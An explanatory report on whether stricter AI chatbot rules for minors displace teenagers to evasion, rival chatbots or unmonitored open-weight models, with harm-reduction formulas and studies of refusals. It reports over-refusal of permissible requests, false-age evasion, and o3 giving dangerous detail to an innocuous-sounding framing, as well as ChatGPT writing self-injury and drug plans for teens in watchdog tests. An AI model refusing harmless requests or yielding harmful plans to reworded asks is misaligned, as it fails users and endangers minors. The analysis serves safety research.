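# When stricter AI safeguards drive young users toward less safe alternatives

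## What makes a chatbot stricter with minors, and where can a refused user go?

Companies that run AI chatbots increasingly treat users under 18 differently from adults. They withhold answers on some topics, switch off some features, alert parents in an emergency, and in a few cases turn minors away. They do this to protect young people from harms such as advice on self-harm or sexual role-play. But a teenager who meets a restriction still has the same reason for using a chatbot, and can easily open another one. *Displacement* means any shift in use that a restriction causes. It can make a stricter rule less beneficial than it appears, and at worst harmful.

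Take a 15-year-old swimmer who asks ChatGPT how many days she can go without food before a competition. The chatbot declines to give a number and suggests that she talk to a parent or a doctor. This is a *refusal*, a reply that declines to do or answer what the user asked. It may be the right reply. It may also be an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request that the chatbot could have answered safely, here perhaps by explaining why fasting before a race is dangerous. Five things can happen next:

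1. She accepts the answer. She drops the question or takes it to her mother, and goes on using ChatGPT for homework.
2. She turns to *evasion*: she stays on the same service and gets round the restriction, for example with a false age.
3. She tries *switching*, and puts the question to another company's chatbot that lacks the restriction.
4. She moves to an *unmonitored channel*, meaning a device, account or service that no parent, school or safety team can see. An extreme case is an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, on a computer at home.
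5. She chooses *stopping*, and gives up chatbots altogether.

These outcomes can overlap, since the chatbot she switches to may also be one her parents know nothing about. Stopping isn't simply the safest outcome for her either, because she loses the good answers along with the bad ones. The problem is hard because OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, would see much the same thing in most of these cases. The conversation about fasting ends whether she talks to her mother or finds a chatbot that writes her a fasting plan. The question is therefore whether a stricter rule lowers harm to young people overall or only on the service that adopts it.

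### Where a provider can tighten

*Strictness* is how much a service withholds from users it treats as minors. A provider can raise it at several levels, and each leaves refused users with different alternatives.

The narrowest level is the single answer, where the provider decides which topics the chatbot will discuss with a minor and in how much depth. A *partial answer*, between a full reply and a refusal, gives general, safe information and leaves out the dangerous detail. The swimmer could learn what fasting does to her body without getting a fasting schedule. A provider can also limit features, such as memory of earlier conversations, push notifications, romantic role-play or session length. These limits apply to every minor, whatever they ask, and most affect *companion chatbots*, which are built for ongoing personal, emotional or role-played conversation.

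Treating minors more strictly depends on first deciding which users are minors. *Age assurance* covers any method of establishing a user's age. The weakest method is to ask for a birthdate and trust the answer. *Age prediction* estimates from behavior whether an account belongs to a minor. An identity check, for instance against a government document, is usually the strongest method. Age prediction mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors, and at any given accuracy a provider can reduce one error only by increasing the other. If it lowers the threshold for treating an account as a teenager's, it catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults. An identity check should make fewer mistakes, but adults have to show documents too, and some of them will leave rather than comply.

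A provider can also alert parents when a conversation turns dangerous, so the teenager loses privacy but keeps full access to the chatbot. The strictest option is to bar minors, as Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, did for open-ended chat in late 2025.

If a chatbot has strict topic rules for minors but relies on a self-declared birthdate, a refused user's easiest option is to enter a false one. Adding an identity check makes evasion harder, so switching to another chatbot becomes relatively more attractive. Excluding minors altogether gives the most users a reason to evade or switch, because it also shuts out teenagers who only want help with algebra.

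### ChatGPT for Teens

The clearest example of a separate teen product is ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on August 18, 2026 and combines most of these levels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Because of the age estimate, a 15-year-old who gives a false birthdate is no longer certain to get the adult version. Users who think the system has misjudged them can verify their age and ask OpenAI to lift the teen protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). How hard the protections are to evade therefore depends a good deal on that verification step, but OpenAI's announcement gives no details about it.

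The teen version applies extra safeguards to self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. The swimmer's question is covered by these safeguards. They follow the under-18 principles in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Under an updated version of those principles, ChatGPT should avoid not just romantic or sexualized role-play with minors but any romantic language, and it should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

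Other parts of the design concern habits and schoolwork. Reminders encourage breaks, and a prompt cautions teenagers before they upload a sensitive image. Study Mode replaces finished answers with guiding questions and step-by-step help, and when a student seems to be looking for a shortcut, a homework reminder redirects them to Study Mode. These are learning tools, as OpenAI says, but they also make the chatbot stricter. A student who wants a finished essay quickly has a reason to open a different chatbot, and far more teenagers use chatbots for homework than for help in a crisis.

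Only parents who have linked their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, manage some settings and receive notifications in limited high-risk situations. OpenAI is adding notifications about eating disorders, while limiting what it shares with the parent.

OpenAI had reason to make ChatGPT stricter with minors. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes tests from the previous year in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky activity but still produced detailed, personalized plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury. Compared with that, a refusal to the swimmer is an improvement if she accepts it. OpenAI has also begun to publish under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. These evaluations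 cover how a model performs in difficult, sensitive cases, but they cannot show where a user goes afterwards.

### How many teenagers, and for what

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly for practical purposes. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used one daily, Courthouse News reported. Pew found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

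A much higher figure for companionship is also widely cited. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, found that 72% had used AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The survey counted dedicated companions such as Character.AI and Replika, but also general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude if the teenager used them as companions, and the 72% includes teenagers who had tried one only once. Pew's 12% is the better starting point for estimating how many teenagers a limit on emotional support would affect. But teenagers also use general-purpose chatbots for companionship, and a rule written for companion apps may not cover that use.

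Children start using AI well before their teenage years. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. More than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. According to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), the polling firm invited the children through parents on its survey panel. This method may well miss some of the least supervised children, who are most relevant to unmonitored use.

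According to Pew figures cited in *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025), 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT, 23% use Gemini and 20% use Meta AI. A change at OpenAI therefore reaches most young users at once. But the three shares add up to 102%, while only 64% of teenagers use any chatbot. The average teenage user therefore already uses about 1.6 of these services, and more if smaller ones are counted. For many of them, switching would mean going back to an app they already know.

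### The rules that push providers

Legislators are pushing providers to be stricter. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states.

California's rules are the most detailed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027.

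An earlier California law, SB 243 of 2025, required chatbot operators to maintain protocols for suicidal users, give minors break reminders and keep sexually explicit material from them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). SB 243's rules for minors applied only when an operator knew that the user was a minor. The new statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age, primarily from an age signal that the operating system or app store supplies, or to apply the main child protections to everyone.

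The default settings for children turn off push notifications and memory across conversations, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and over. They also limit use to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or hide their use. The statute expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so legislators evidently considered over-refusal too.

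The statute is looser on parental alerts than the news coverage suggests. Lecher describes a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute requires an operator facing a credible and imminent threat to do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, if this does not risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. The operator has a firmer duty to tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves on the basis of the conversations.

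Two features of the law could affect whether young users move to other chatbots. The two-hour cap covers only the chatbots under one operator's control, so a teenager who reaches it on one company's service gets a new two-hour allowance on another's. The law also exempts operators that exclude children from most of its requirements. They must still establish users' ages and publish a description of how they do so, but they don't have to provide the risk assessments, default settings and crisis protocols for children. Excluding children may therefore be the cheaper way for a small company to comply.

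The GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and create new crimes for knowingly offering minors companions that produce sexual content, according to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. The bill has been on the Senate calendar since May 11, according to its official file, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). No floor vote appears to have followed, and the bill is not law.

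An earlier draft of the bill could have covered nearly every chatbot. Lawmakers narrowed it to companion chatbots after criticism, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF still opposes the bill over concerns about privacy, online speech and parental choice. Ambrose objects more broadly that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans did not work for social media and that legislators are now copying them. Both critics are arguing about policy design, and neither estimates how many teenagers would move elsewhere. A Senate committee has also advanced four other child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package the House has already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

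In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that, from March 2026, require companion chatbot services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties, which then covered only some chatbots, to all of them.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these rules protect minors. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI and found that for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm. The review covers computing conferences, so it would miss clinical trials. California's risk assessments will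 add some information from 2027, but each one covers only the operator's own chatbot. If ChatGPT refuses the swimmer and she gets her fasting plan elsewhere, OpenAI does not have to count that harm. If the other service officially bars minors, its operator does not have to write an assessment.

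## When does a stricter rule raise total harm?

A provider that doesn't count the conversations that moved elsewhere will nearly always see a stricter rule as beneficial. Drug policy researchers are familiar with this problem, because a crackdown can reduce the number of people who use a drug and still make it more dangerous for those who carry on. Much of the relevant theory comes from *harm reduction*, the public-health approach that aims to lower the damage a behavior does even if people continue it.

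### Use times harm per use

In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the policy scholar Robert MacCoun distinguished three ways of limiting the damage from a risky behavior: discourage people from it, get them to do it less, or make it less harmful when they do it. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, combine the three in one formula, which they sum over the different types of harm:

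Total harm = number of users × amount each one uses × average harm per use

For a chatbot, the first two factors give the number of conversations. The third is the average harm per conversation, across the many that do no damage and the few that do a lot.

The factors also affect each other. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), written to assess safer tobacco products, notes that people may use a product more once it seems less dangerous. Cars are the best-studied case. Later research found that drivers of safer cars did speed more but that deaths and injuries still fell, refuting an early study in which the added risk-taking erased the benefit. One estimate is that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%, even though more pedestrians and cyclists died. Whether a harmful response cancels the benefit of a safety measure depends on the size of the response,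 and the Institute of Medicine concluded that theory alone usually can't settle that in advance.

Tobacco researchers use the term *risk/use equilibrium* for the point at which growth in use exactly cancels a fall in risk. If a new product carries a tenth of the risk, use has to grow tenfold before total harm returns to its original level. A stricter chatbot lowers risk for the teenagers who stay, but some leave for something riskier. The equivalent point is reached when enough of them have left to cancel the benefit.

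### Benign and malign displacement

Criminologists have a similar worry that if the police protect one street, burglars may move to the next. Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* explains the distinction Barr and Pease introduced in 1990 between "benign" and "malign" displacement. Displacement is benign if, for example, offenders turn to less serious crimes, and malign if it makes matters worse. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, one area has 100 fewer crimes and a comparison area has 50 more, for a net reduction of 50 crimes. But counting crimes isn't enough, because a shift from robbery to petty theft is an improvement even if every offender carries on, and a shift toward more vulnerable victims can increase harm.

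Suppose the 15-year-old swimmer takes her question about fasting to another chatbot. If that chatbot also explains the danger and declines to write a plan, the displacement is benign. It may be benign even if the second chatbot is somewhat laxer than ChatGPT for Teens, as long as its answer is safer than the one ChatGPT would have given her before it became stricter. She ends up worse off than under the old rule only if the second chatbot is more harmful than ChatGPT was then.

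The evidence from crime prevention is fairly reassuring. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, displacement is the exception, and when it occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gain. Barnes cites John Eck's 1993 review of 33 studies, of which 18 found no displacement and none found complete displacement. But Barnes gives reasons to distrust such results. Successful programs are more likely to be evaluated and published, many studies had too few crimes to detect a shift, and most looked for only one or two of the six ways crime can move.

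Familiarity with the alternatives is another reason not to extend this optimism to chatbots. Eck proposed that offenders are less likely to switch to an alternative they know less well. A burglar can't easily become a credit-card fraudster, but the average teenage chatbot user already uses more than one chatbot, and the swimmer can paste the same question into another app in seconds. Displacement should therefore be more common among chatbot users than among burglars, though we would need data to know how much more.

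### The break-even share

Let L be the expected harm of a conversation under the lenient rule, S its harm under the strict rule, and A its harm on the alternative service. The difference between A and S is the *harm gap*, the extra expected harm when the same conversation takes place on the alternative instead of the restricted service. The *break-even share* is the share of users who must switch before the stricter rule raises total harm. If each user has one conversation, and everyone who doesn't switch accepts the rule:

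Break-even share = (L − S) / (A − S)

The values in the following examples are invented for illustration. Suppose L is 3, S is 1 and A is 8, on an arbitrary scale. Under the lenient rule, 100 conversations produce 300 units of harm. Under the strict rule, they produce 100 units if nobody leaves, which is 200 fewer. Each conversation that moves to the alternative adds 7 units, because its harm is 8 instead of 1. The strict rule therefore raises total harm if more than 2/7 of the conversations, or about 29%, move to the alternative.

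The break-even share depends only on relative harms. If all three values were ten times as large, it would still be 29%. A provider therefore needs to know only how the harms under its two rules and the alternative compare, not their absolute size. The formula also reproduces the criminologists' distinction. If A is lower than L, the break-even share exceeds 100%, so total harm would be lower than under the lenient rule even if every user switched.

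The simple version holds the number of conversations fixed, which is probably wrong in both directions. Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, model the introduction of a less harmful substitute for an addictive product, such as e-cigarettes for smokers. Whether health improves depends on how enjoyable and addictive the substitute is, and on how well it replaces the original. The substitute can worsen health by attracting people who would otherwise have abstained. Similarly, a lenient mainstream chatbot might be safer than the worst companion apps but appealing enough to draw in teenagers who would not otherwise have confided in a chatbot. If the lenient rule generated 20 extra conversations for every 100, each with a harm of 3, total harm under that rule would be 360 and the break-even share would rise to about 37%.

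However, teenagers who switch may talk more on the new service. A service that ignores California's two-hour daily cap, for instance, gives them more time. If they have 1.5 conversations there for every one that moves, A is effectively 12 and the break-even share drops to about 18%.

Some people will object to the comparison itself, perhaps because they believe a company must not write a fasting plan for a child, whatever another company would do. MacCoun and Martin concede that their framework cannot help people who think certain moral beliefs trump consequences, though they add that few people in the drug debate are so strict in practice. The objection is strongest for content such as sexual role-play with a 13-year-old, which hardly anyone would want a provider to supply just to keep the child from going elsewhere. It is much weaker for questions about dieting or low mood, where the provider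 is choosing between several defensible answers.

### Users who evade or stop

Not everyone who rejects a restriction switches. Suppose that 10 of the 100 users evade the rule and get the same answers as before, at a harm of 3 each, and another 10 stop using chatbots, at a harm of 0. If the remaining 80 all accept the rule, total harm is 110, which is 190 below the break-even total of 300. Each user who switches instead of accepting adds 7 units, so the rule breaks even when about 27% of all users switch.

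Setting the harm at 0 is generous, because it assumes that those who stop lose nothing. If they lose help they needed and their harm is 2, the total before any switching is 130 and the break-even share falls to about 24%. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, discuss whether the benefits of drug use should offset its harms, and expect most people to leave the benefits out. Leaving benefits out would be hard to defend here, where they may include an explanation of how to report abuse.

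Evasion can cancel a rule's benefit, but it raises total harm only if evaders end up with something worse than they had before. If all 100 users evaded the rule at a harm of 3 each, total harm would be 300, the same as before. Total harm could rise if a false age got users an adult version with fewer protections than the old default.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which presents an economic model of open-weight AI, finds that safeguards skilled users can remove are still worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the obstacles they create for people using AI defensively and any other lost benefits, after allowing for differences in irreversible losses. The paper concerns people who misuse AI against others, not teenagers at risk themselves, but the same reasoning applies. A rule that a determined 15-year-old can get around may still protect the many teenagers who never try.

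### Why the last steps are the likeliest to backfire

A provider rarely chooses between one lenient rule and one strict rule. It tightens in steps, and can ask of each step whether it is worth taking. Let m be the share of users who have already switched. The provider should keep tightening as long as

(1 − m) × the fall in S > the rise in m × (A − S)

The left side is the benefit to users who are still there, and the right side is the added harm from driving more of them out. The comparison is exact for a step of any size if m is the share before the step and S is the harm after it. The table applies this to questions about food and weight, again using invented values, with A at 8.

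| Rule for minors | Harm per conversation on the service (S) | Share that has switched (m) | Total harm per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.0 | 0% | 300 |
| Refuse fasting plans | 1.8 | 3% | 199 |
| Also refuse calorie targets | 1.2 | 8% | 174 |
| Also refuse every question about food or weight | 1.0 | 18% | 226 |

The first two restrictions reduce total harm, but the last one raises it. The last restriction lowers harm by 0.2 units for each of the 92 users who were still there, or about 18 units. But it also drives out another 10 users, which adds 7 units of harm for each of them, or 70 units, so total harm rises by about 52. A provider could easily miss this increase because only 18% of users have switched, well below the break-even share of 29%, and total harm is still much lower than under the lenient rule.

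Later restrictions are more likely than earlier ones to raise total harm, for several reasons. A sensible provider deals with the most dangerous answers first, so later restrictions remove less harm. They also affect more ordinary use. Few teenagers want a fasting plan, but many have questions about food, and restricting those answers gives them a reason to try another app. The harm gap also grows as the service becomes safer, because users who leave lose more protection. Users who have already left get no benefit from further tightening.

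This pattern depends on the order in which the provider acts. If it starts with a broad ban on sensitive topics and blocks dangerous answers only later, the early steps may be the ones that backfire. The pattern also depends on whether users notice the changes. The Institute of Medicine quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who found no measurable change in drivers' behavior when safety measures were largely invisible to them. The chatbot equivalent might be a model that flatters less or leaves a dangerous detail out of an otherwise full answer. Such a change can reduce S while hardly affecting m, so it may be worth making even on a service that is already strict.

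### When the riskiest users move

Users surely differ in risk, but the example so far has treated them all alike. Suppose that 10 of the 100 users are at high risk, and that a conversation with one of them carries 21 times the expected harm of a conversation with anyone else, under every rule and on every service. The averages can stay at 3, 1 and 8. The high-risk users then account for 70% of all harm, and each carries seven times the average.

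If only high-risk users switch, each one adds 49 units of harm instead of 7, so the strict rule's gain of 200 is gone once about 4% of all users have left, or four of the ten at high risk. If only low-risk users switch, the break-even share is about 86%. The averages alone therefore don't determine the break-even share. If those who switch carry *r* times the average risk, it is the share calculated from the averages divided by *r*.

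Drug use shows that averages can mislead. MacCoun and Martin find that harm falls disproportionately on the heaviest users, because most users of a drug take little and a small minority take a great deal. Caulkins and Reuter describe a period in which far fewer Americans reported using cocaine while cocaine-related emergency room visits rose dramatically. In a 1991 survey, fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help for their drug use. The number at serious risk could therefore grow while the much larger number of casual users shrank. Similarly, a provider could see fewer conversations about dieting after a new restriction while the number of users at serious risk grows.

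Harm from chatbots is probably similarly uneven, since most teenagers use them for information and schoolwork. It is less clear whether the teenagers at highest risk are also the most likely to switch. The Institute of Medicine cites research on seat belt laws suggesting that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing a belt. According to *The Great Ban* (2024), some of Reddit's most toxic users left after a mass ban of communities and probably took their behavior to other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined two banned Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, and concluded that a ban may leave a smaller but more extreme community elsewhere.

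These comparisons apply only partly to teenagers using chatbots. The Reddit communities moved as groups, whose members could encourage each other, whereas a teenager usually switches chatbots alone. Toxic users also mainly harm other people, while the concern here is harm to the teenager. In both cases, though, a strong motive makes a restriction easier to reject, and a swimmer with an eating disorder has a stronger motive to find a fasting plan than one who is merely curious. But a teenager in distress may also be too exhausted or discouraged to look for a second chatbot, and may stop asking anyone. The users who leave are therefore not necessarily typical, nor are they necessarily the ones in most danger.

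### What has to be measured

To use the formula on a real restriction, a provider or regulator needs five quantities:

- The share of users who evade, and what protection they have left afterwards. A provider can catch some false ages, but it doesn't know how many it has missed.
- The share who switch. Age checks on adult websites have produced some of the more direct measurements, but a chatbot company normally sees only that an account has gone quiet.
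- The share who stop, and whether they lost help they needed.
- The harm gap. This requires putting the same conversations to both services and judging the answers, including what happens over weeks of use. Caulkins and Reuter point out that there is no common unit for very different harms, so any single figure will involve a judgment about how to weigh, say, a bad diet plan against emotional dependence.
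- Who moves. A survey that reports only the average share of teenagers who switch can't supply this. It has to ask about risk as well, and reach the teenagers who are hardest to survey.

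## What do users do after a refusal, and does its form matter?

A chatbot company can see when a refused user stops writing, but it can't easily tell whether the refusal was the reason. People who ask about risky topics may have shorter conversations anyway. To test this with a randomized experiment, the company would have to answer some requests it considers dangerous. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) presents a way to estimate the effect of refusals from existing conversation logs. The title stands for "refusal aversion in the wild", where refusal aversion is users' tendency to leave after a refusal.

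### Chance as a substitute for an experiment

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it another time. Kireyev looked for such cases in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations. In one example, two users of Vicuna-13b, an open-weight model, asked for the same violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who wrote back. If chance decides who gets the refusal, the effect of refusals can be estimated from the average difference over many such conversations, though not from a single pair.

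The method has four steps:

1. Another language model reads the chatbot's first reply in each conversation and labels it as a refusal or not.
2. An automatic moderation tool scores the risk of the user's first message. Kireyev keeps only conversations with at least a slight risk, because refusals are concentrated there.
3. Software turns each first message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers. Kireyev can then compare refused requests with answered ones that have nearly the same meaning and risk score.
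4. The outcome is whether the conversation has a third message. The first is the user's request and the second is the chatbot's reply, so a third message means that the user wrote again.

The study aims to estimate how much a refusal, compared with an answer, changes the probability that a user writes again, averaged over the conversations that were refused. We can't observe what those users would have done if they had received an answer, so the study needs near-identical requests that were answered.

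Strict matching wastes most of the data. Vicuna-13b had 2,207 risky conversations, including 537 refusals, but they yielded only 61 matched pairs under one of the matching rules. The main estimate therefore uses every risky conversation and combines two statistical models. One predicts from the request how likely the user is to write again after a refusal and after an answer, and the other predicts how likely the chatbot is to refuse. With enough data, the estimate is sound if either model is right. (Kireyev describes the result as the effect on refused conversations, but the formula in the paper is the standard one for the average over all risky conversations.)

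Users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to write back after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. A company that simply counts departures after refusals could therefore blame its safeguards for losing many users who would have left anyway.

The study covers 15 models, some of which appear in more than one dataset. Of the 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was smaller for later GPT-4 releases, at 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

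The other six combinations showed no clear effect. In one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo on a set of especially risky conversations, users seemed to write again 8.2 points more often after a refusal, though the margin of error ran from −5.9 to +22.2. Kireyev traced this to persistent users. Of their messages after a refusal, 41% were blank but still counted as writing again. Among the rest, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. A provider that looked only at whether users stayed would have counted this group as a success, even though many of them were trying to get around the refusal.

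### Why leaving is not the same as switching

The logs end when the user stops writing and don't record where anyone went next, so the loss of 3 to 17 points can't be read as the share of users who switch or compared with the break-even share.

The figure can also miss switching. Suppose the swimmer wanted only one answer. She would close the app and never send another message whether a lenient rule gave her the plan or a strict rule refused it, but after a refusal she would take the question to a competitor. Kireyev's measure records the same outcome in both cases, so the refusal appears to have no effect. The true share of switchers could be higher or lower than the measured loss.

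Observing only one conversation can also miscount losses. It counts a user who leaves after a refusal as lost even if they return the next morning, and it misses a user who writes back to complain and then deletes the app.

The estimates are also a poor guide to how teenagers behave today. The logs don't include users' ages, and Kireyev warns that both datasets come from research-related sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The models named in the results date from 2023 to 2025, and the study covers only conversations that began in English. Even for a single model, the result depended on who was using it. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the result by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in the riskier set.

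The estimate would also be biased if some feature of a request that the software failed to capture affected both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 combinations, such a hidden factor would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold to overturn the result. That is reassuring for those six but less so for the others.

The same dependence makes the strictest services the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, often so predictably that Kireyev could not find enough comparable answered ones, and it failed the test for precision. A teen chatbot that refuses every request for a fasting plan would have the same problem. Its operator would have to compare users before and after the change in its rules, or compare users it treats differently at the same time.

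### When users can see the alternative

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, users enter a request, see replies from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. This is closer to the choice a teenager faces with two apps on her phone. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request.

When users compared replies from two models, ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, won 8% of the time overall and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary reply. Users were apparently more forgiving of refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, which won 16% of the time.

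Users also penalized refusals slightly less when they could see a reason for them. Pasch ran the requests that had led to ethical refusals through a moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of the time for flagged requests and 7% for the rest, many of which were jokes or questions about things like cheating in video games. Refusals of sexual or violent requests won only about 5% of the time. Providers have good reason to be strict with minors on these topics, and Pasch doesn't treat the low scores as a case for relaxing the rules.

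The votes show which reply people prefer when they can see both, and the 4% suggests that a refusal will rarely win that comparison. But they don't measure how many people would look for a second reply after a refusal. Voting takes no effort, while a teenager has to open another app and may not know in advance which one will answer. Arena users also chose to test chatbots, so they are hardly typical teenagers.

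Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use data from the same website, now called LMArena, to model how users choose between chatbots when some are more likely to refuse. They find that proprietary models give better replies but refuse more, which allows weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. This fits the worry about switching, since users with risky requests would accept a worse chatbot to get an answer. But the paper estimates market shares from a model fitted to votes, and it did not observe these users changing services.

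How often a chatbot refuses also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 replies from a system that refused never, occasionally or frequently. Participants preferred correct answers to false ones, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones. Refusals also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

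The refusals in this experiment were for lack of knowledge rather than for safety, and Pasch's results suggest that users would react worse to safety refusals. Some teenagers could realistically face frequent refusals, particularly if parental controls block harmless questions along with dangerous ones. If a provider keeps forbidding more topics, polite explanations may therefore stop helping at about the point where the provider needs them most.

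### Does a partial answer go down better?

If the number of refusals matters, a provider can reduce it by saying something useful in place of a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to this. They recruited 480 American adults, who each judged eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in all. Before each one, participants read a motive to adopt, either harmless or malicious. For a request for classic jokes, the harmless motive was to collect them for a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to rework them to offend people. They then saw one of five kinds of reply:

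- a direct refusal, without a reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable detail
- a full answer

Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. Full answers did best, followed by partial compliance, which had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on all the ratings of positive qualities. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. The motive assigned to participants made little difference overall. Whether the reply matched their expectations of the chatbot mattered most.

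The study measured perceptions, not behavior. Participants who said they would use a chatbot again might still leave it for one that offers more. They were also role-playing and had no personal need for the information. A swimmer who badly wants to lose weight before Saturday may care less about the tone of the reply than about not getting a plan.

Kireyev's logs contain a little evidence about what users do after a refusal. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the share of users who wrote again by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. Pasch also found that longer refusals won more votes. For ethical refusals, each standard deviation of added length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. These results agree with Zheng and colleagues' finding that the form of the reply matters. But longer refusals may differ from short ones in other ways, and none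 of the three studies tracked whether anyone went to another service.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that *appears* cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing that the chatbot has held anything back. This concealment may be part of why people liked these responses, but it could be risky with a teenager, who may take an incomplete answer for a complete one. The chatbot could instead say openly that it is leaving out, for instance, calorie targets, and explain why. That would be more honest, but it might lose some of the advantage the experiment found, and no study here has compared the two approaches.

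Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they seldom complied partially on their own, and did so less often than they used the other alternatives to a full answer. The study also tested several reward models, which score replies during training so that a chatbot learns to produce those with high scores. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining a request. Training on these scores teaches a chatbot to avoid partial compliance, even though people in the study liked it best of the alternatives.

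### Training a chatbot to answer safely

OpenAI changed the reward it uses to train its models. Its earlier models learned to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse, which works badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives.

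*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave full technical details when a potentially dangerous question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a blunter version asked for the same information. The safeguard depended on how suspicious the request sounded rather than on how dangerous the answer would be. In the same way, a teenager who honestly explained why she wanted to fast could be refused, while a classmate who worded the question neutrally could get a fasting plan.

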